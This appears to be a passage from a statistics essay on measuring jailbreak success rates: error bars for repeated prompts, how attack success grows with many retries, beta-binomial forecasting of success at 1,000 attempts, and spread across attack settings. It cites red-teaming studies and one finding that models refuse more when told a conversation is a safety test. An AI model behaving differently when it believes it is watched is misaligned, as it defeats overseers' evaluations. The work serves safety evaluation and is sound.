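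The method fails in the same way when harm is concentrated in a few prompts. In the example where 15 of 100 prompts account for all the harm, the fitted beta-binomial has one peak at 0 and another at 20. It predicts a count of 20 for about 15% of prompts, so the method flags none of the 15. Desmet and colleagues add an adjustment for distributions with two peaks, but by default it applies only when the average rate is below 10% or above 90%, so it would not change the fit here. The 15 prompts would still be obvious in a histogram.

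## What unequal rates change in jailbreak and safety results

The ten prompts in the worked example gave 30 harmful responses out of 200, or 15%. If the responses were independent and all the prompts had the same rate, the standard error would be √(0.15 × 0.85/200), or 2.5 percentage points. When the prompts' rates differ, the standard error is 4.1 points for estimating the average rate across similar prompts, and 2.4 points for estimating the average rate of these ten alone. Unequal rates also change how fast the risk of a harmful response grows when an attacker keeps retrying.

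### Error bars for new prompts and for the same prompts

Suppose the ten prompts are a random sample from a wider population. Each count has a variance of np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ], and the overall rate p̂ is the sum of K such counts divided by Kn. Its variance is therefore p(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]/(Kn), which splits into two terms:

Var(p̂) = p(1−p)[ρ/K + (1−ρ)/(Kn)]

The term ρ/K reflects which prompts happened to be in the sample, and (1−ρ)/(Kn) reflects the randomness of the responses. With K = 10, n = 20 and ρ = 0.085, the two terms are 0.0085 and 0.0046, which gives the standard error of 4.1 points. Collecting more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. Even with a million responses to each of the ten prompts, the standard error would be 3.3 points.

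Survey statisticians call the dispersion factor, 1 + (n−1)ρ, the design effect. It is 2.6 here, so the 200 responses provide as much information about new prompts as 76 independent ones. The evaluator can get the same standard error without estimating ρ by dividing the standard deviation of the ten observed rates (12.9 percentage points) by √10. With so few prompts, she should also use the t distribution, which gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 24%, compared with 10% to 20% from the binomial formula.

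A developer who runs the same list before every release may care only about that list. The prompts are then fixed, so the ρ/K term disappears and the standard error is 2.4 points. This is slightly below the binomial value for the same reason that counts are underdispersed when every character answers the same questions.

The two standard errors can be much further apart. In the example where 15 of 100 prompts always fail and the rest never do, the standard error is zero for the same prompts and 3.6 points for a new sample of 100 prompts. Treating 20 responses per prompt as 2,000 independent trials gives 0.8 points, which is too large for the same prompts and too small for a new sample.

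An evaluator therefore has to decide what the rate describes before calculating an error bar. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a guide to this, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the guide distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider set of questions they resemble. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

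The summary also gives a real example of equal averages with different spreads. A set of models averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning questions, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. Results on the table questions were more consistent across repeated runs of the same question, but varied more between questions. The table questions therefore have a higher ρ, and repeated runs reduce the noise in their average by less.

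### More prompts or more responses

Here are the standard errors for several designs, with an overall rate of 15% and ρ = 0.085:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error for new prompts (points) | Standard error for the same prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
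| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Spreading 200 responses over 200 prompts gives a better estimate of the harmful-response rate on new prompts than increasing the responses to the original ten prompts from 200 to 2,000. But for testing whether rates differ across prompts, fewer prompts with more responses each give more power.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repetition helps on programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, under two sets of instructions. The median ρ was 0.744, excluding two models with inconsistent settings. An interval that treated all 495 runs of a model as independent was about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide for the same 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard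 were too close to separate.

Repeating each problem endlessly would reduce the variance for new problems to ρ times its value with one run each. This would narrow a confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, but by 71% with the ten prompts' ρ of 0.085, so repetition can help much more when ρ is low. ρ was high in the programming study because about 80% of the problems were either passed every time or failed every time. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and ρ might be lower at the higher temperatures common in studies of repeated sampling.

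New prompts also cost money to write and check. If a prompt costs c times as much as one response, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

n = √(c(1−ρ)/ρ)

responses per prompt. At a cost ratio of 100, this is about 6 responses when ρ is 0.744 and 33 when it is 0.085. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate ρ, after which most of the money should usually go to new problems.

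### Small datasets and paired comparisons

Beyer and colleagues found that the common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers test as few as 40 of them. With one response per prompt and a success rate of 50%, a 95% interval for new prompts extends about 15 percentage points either way with 40 prompts, 10 points with 100 and 4 points with 500. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 2,400 prompts.

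Their call for larger datasets therefore follows from the variance formula when the results are supposed to hold beyond the dataset. As they point out, though, real-world prompts may come from a different distribution, so even a large dataset doesn't guarantee that the results will generalize, and no standard error calculated from the dataset accounts for this difference.

Comparing two models takes fewer prompts if both answer the same ones. Suppose each has an average rate of 15% on 100 prompts, with 20 responses per prompt and ρ = 0.085. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the difference between their rates has a standard error of 1.8 points. If they share the prompts, and both models have the same rate as each other on every prompt, the differences between prompts cancel and the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

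*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used such a design to test whether models refuse more when told that a conversation is a safety test. Four models each received 199 harmful prompts in six languages with five different introductions, giving 23,880 responses. Explicitly announcing the test raised the refusal rate by 13.8 percentage points on average.

Garg and colleagues grouped the responses by prompt in their regression because treating them as independent "would understate the standard errors". That is true for an average refusal rate. But for the difference in refusal rates between two introductions on the same prompts, ignoring the grouping would more often overstate the standard error, because a prompt that models nearly always refuse raises both rates. They also used the McNemar test, which avoids the problem by counting only the prompts whose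 label changed between two introductions.

### When one success is enough

A request with a success rate of θ resists N independent attempts with probability (1−θ)^N. The expected share of requests that succeed at least once is therefore

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1−θ)^N]

where E is again the average over requests. Putting the overall rate p into this formula in place of the separate θ's gives 1 − (1−p)^N, which is too high whenever the rates differ and N is at least 2. Extra successes on an easy request add nothing, because one is enough, while the hard requests remain unbroken. For a given average, equal rates give the highest possible ASR@N.

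The gap can be enormous. All three columns below have an average success rate of 1% per attempt:

| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Rates from Beta(0.1, 9.9) | One request in ten at 10%, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% | 10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 10% |

The two columns with unequal rates also have the same ρ, about 0.09. An evaluator who knows the average and ρ can calculate the error bars exactly, but she can't tell whether 1,000 attempts will break 10% of the requests or 37%. Collecting twenty responses per request would hardly help, since about 89% of the requests would show no success under the beta distribution and about 91% under the other distribution.

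ASR@N describes an attacker who keeps trying the same request. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a random request for each attempt and accepts any harmful response. If the average rate is p, this attacker's chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1−p)^N, however unequal the rates are. When p is 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 attempts in all three cases.

### Why hard requests set the pace

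After many attempts, the requests that still resist are mostly those with rates below about 1/N. How fast ASR@N keeps rising therefore depends on how many rates lie close to zero. For a beta distribution, the share of requests that still resist is approximately

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. If α is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the share that resists. If α is 0.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many attempts.

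Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a more general version. The average chance that a request still resists after N attempts follows a power law in N if the density of success rates near zero does, and only then under mild conditions. They were trying to explain earlier jailbreak data on 159 HarmBench requests. The chance that any one request still resists falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over requests fell much more slowly for most models because a few requests had tiny success rates. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, and its ASR rose faster than a power law.

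### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues use the same relationship to predict ASR@N from a smaller number of attempts. Their method, called SABER, makes n attempts at each request, fits a beta-binomial distribution to the counts by maximum likelihood, and extends the observed ASR@n with

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

They tested it on 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination they ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1,000, then tried to predict it from 100 attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the detailed results average to 1.66.)

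The baseline calculates each request's chance of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1−θ)^N, where θ is the request's observed success rate. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, the baseline therefore predicts that it will never succeed. But a request with a true rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a 95% chance of at least one in 1,000. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the baseline predicted a success rate of 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%, while the true rate was 92.6%.

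The ranking of attacks can depend on N. With the same model and judge, the random text changes succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on a single attempt, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. A table of single-attempt success rates would therefore rank the two in the wrong order for anyone worried about persistent attackers.

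The fitted values of α were 0.37 for the text changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM. The formula from Feng and colleagues implies that risk grows more slowly with N when α is small, although they write that it "amplifies rapidly". Cutting the share of resisting requests to a tenth takes about 500 times as many attempts when α is 0.37 and nearly 2 million times as many when it is 0.16.

They also reverse the formula to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of the requests. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These extrapolations are modest, extending to at most about two and a half times the number of attempts already made.

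The average error of 1.66 points applies to the same 159 requests. If the ASR@1,000 is 75%, the result on a new sample of 159 requests would still vary around the population value with a standard error of 3.4 points, however well the method predicts. Their simulations also support testing more requests over making more attempts per request. With 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise at about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. HarmBench has too few requests for that, so they recommend using all of them and using the remaining attempts for repeats.

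Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also use a beta-binomial for such predictions, but give harder problems a larger share of the attempts. This makes sense because problems with few or no successes provide most of the information about large N.

### How well the beta distribution fits

SABER assumes that the success rates follow a beta distribution. Feng and colleagues checked this assumption with a chi-squared test and with counts simulated from the fitted model, then merged the p-values. At the 5% level, 9 of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed.

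The chi-squared results alone look less reassuring. Three of the 12 p-values were below 0.05 and another was exactly 0.050, whereas about one p-value that low would be expected if the beta distribution were correct. Feng and colleagues suggest that the method holds up even where the fit is poor. It did beat the baseline in all three combinations with p-values below 0.05, but those combinations also had the three largest prediction errors (6.05, 3.18 and 2.29 points). The method underestimated the risk in 9 of the 12 combinations.

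Schaeffer and colleagues had a different problem when they fitted a close relative of the beta distribution. This distribution allows any rate between 0 and 1, but in most of their data the highest rate was much lower, such as 0.01 or 0.1. They got a good fit only after adding a third parameter for the maximum rate.

A passing result also gives little information about the smallest rates, which matter most for large N. Under a beta distribution, no request has a rate of exactly zero, so every request eventually succeeds. Some requests may never succeed, however, for instance because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension, usually called a zero-inflated model, in which a share π of requests has a rate of zero and the rates of the rest follow a beta distribution. The ASR@N then levels off at 1 − π instead of rising to 100%.

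Without this extension, SABER overestimates the ASR in the case where one request in ten has a 10% success rate per attempt and the rest have a rate of zero. Fitting a beta-binomial to 100 attempts per request gives an α of about 0.03. SABER would then predict an ASR of about 16% at 1,000 attempts and 32% at a million, when the true figure is 10% at both.

A distribution of rates with two peaks can cause the opposite error. Suppose half the requests have a rate of 10% and half a rate of 0.1%. A fit to 100 attempts per request gives an α of about 0.35 and a prediction that about 80% of requests will have succeeded by 1,000 attempts, close to the true 82%. At 10,000 attempts, the prediction is about 91%, but practically every request has succeeded by then. The prediction is too low because the smooth curve includes some requests with rates far below 0.1%, when no request has a rate that low.

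The fit at 100 attempts can't rule out either error. ADV-LLM succeeded on 75.2% of the requests to GPT-4.1-mini in 1,000 attempts. With an α of 0.16, the ASR would reach about 92% after a million attempts, but if the remaining requests never succeed, it would stay at 75%. To choose between these forecasts, an evaluator can concentrate further attempts on the requests that have never succeeded. A request with no successes in 1,000 attempts may still have a success rate of up to 0.3%, so she can only put an upper limit on its rate. She also has to check any rare successes by hand, in case they are false positives from the judge.

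### Spread across attack settings

All of these calculations hold the attack fixed, but the success rates of most attacks also depend on settings that the researcher must choose. An error bar computed from one set of choices doesn't include this variation. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the software and settings. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without the usual system message (standing instructions placed before the conversation).

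Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report the average over all the settings they tried as well as the best result. They also propose reporting the share of requests that succeeded under at least one setting. For an attack with 36 combinations of settings, tested on 100 HarmBench requests, the results were:

| Model | Average setting | Best setting | At least one setting |
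|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

On Mistral 7B, the best setting succeeded five times as often as the average one. Choosing the best of 36 results also favours lucky ones, just as the prompt with the most harmful responses tends to produce fewer on a retest. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another.

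The last column is harder to interpret. Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings break different requests, so a defender who prepares only for the best setting will miss many. But trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts, and ASR@N rises with N even when every attempt uses the same setting.

Chance alone could produce gaps of this size. Three versions of another attack succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests to Mistral 7B, and at least one version succeeded on 48%. If each version succeeded independently of the others, we would expect 49%. The same calculation for the 36 settings on Llama 3.1 8B gives 64%, well above the observed 43%, so those successes tended to fall on the same requests. To find out whether varying the settings succeeds on requests that repeating one setting doesn't, a researcher would have to run the best setting 36 times on every request and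 compare how many requests each approach succeeded on at least once.
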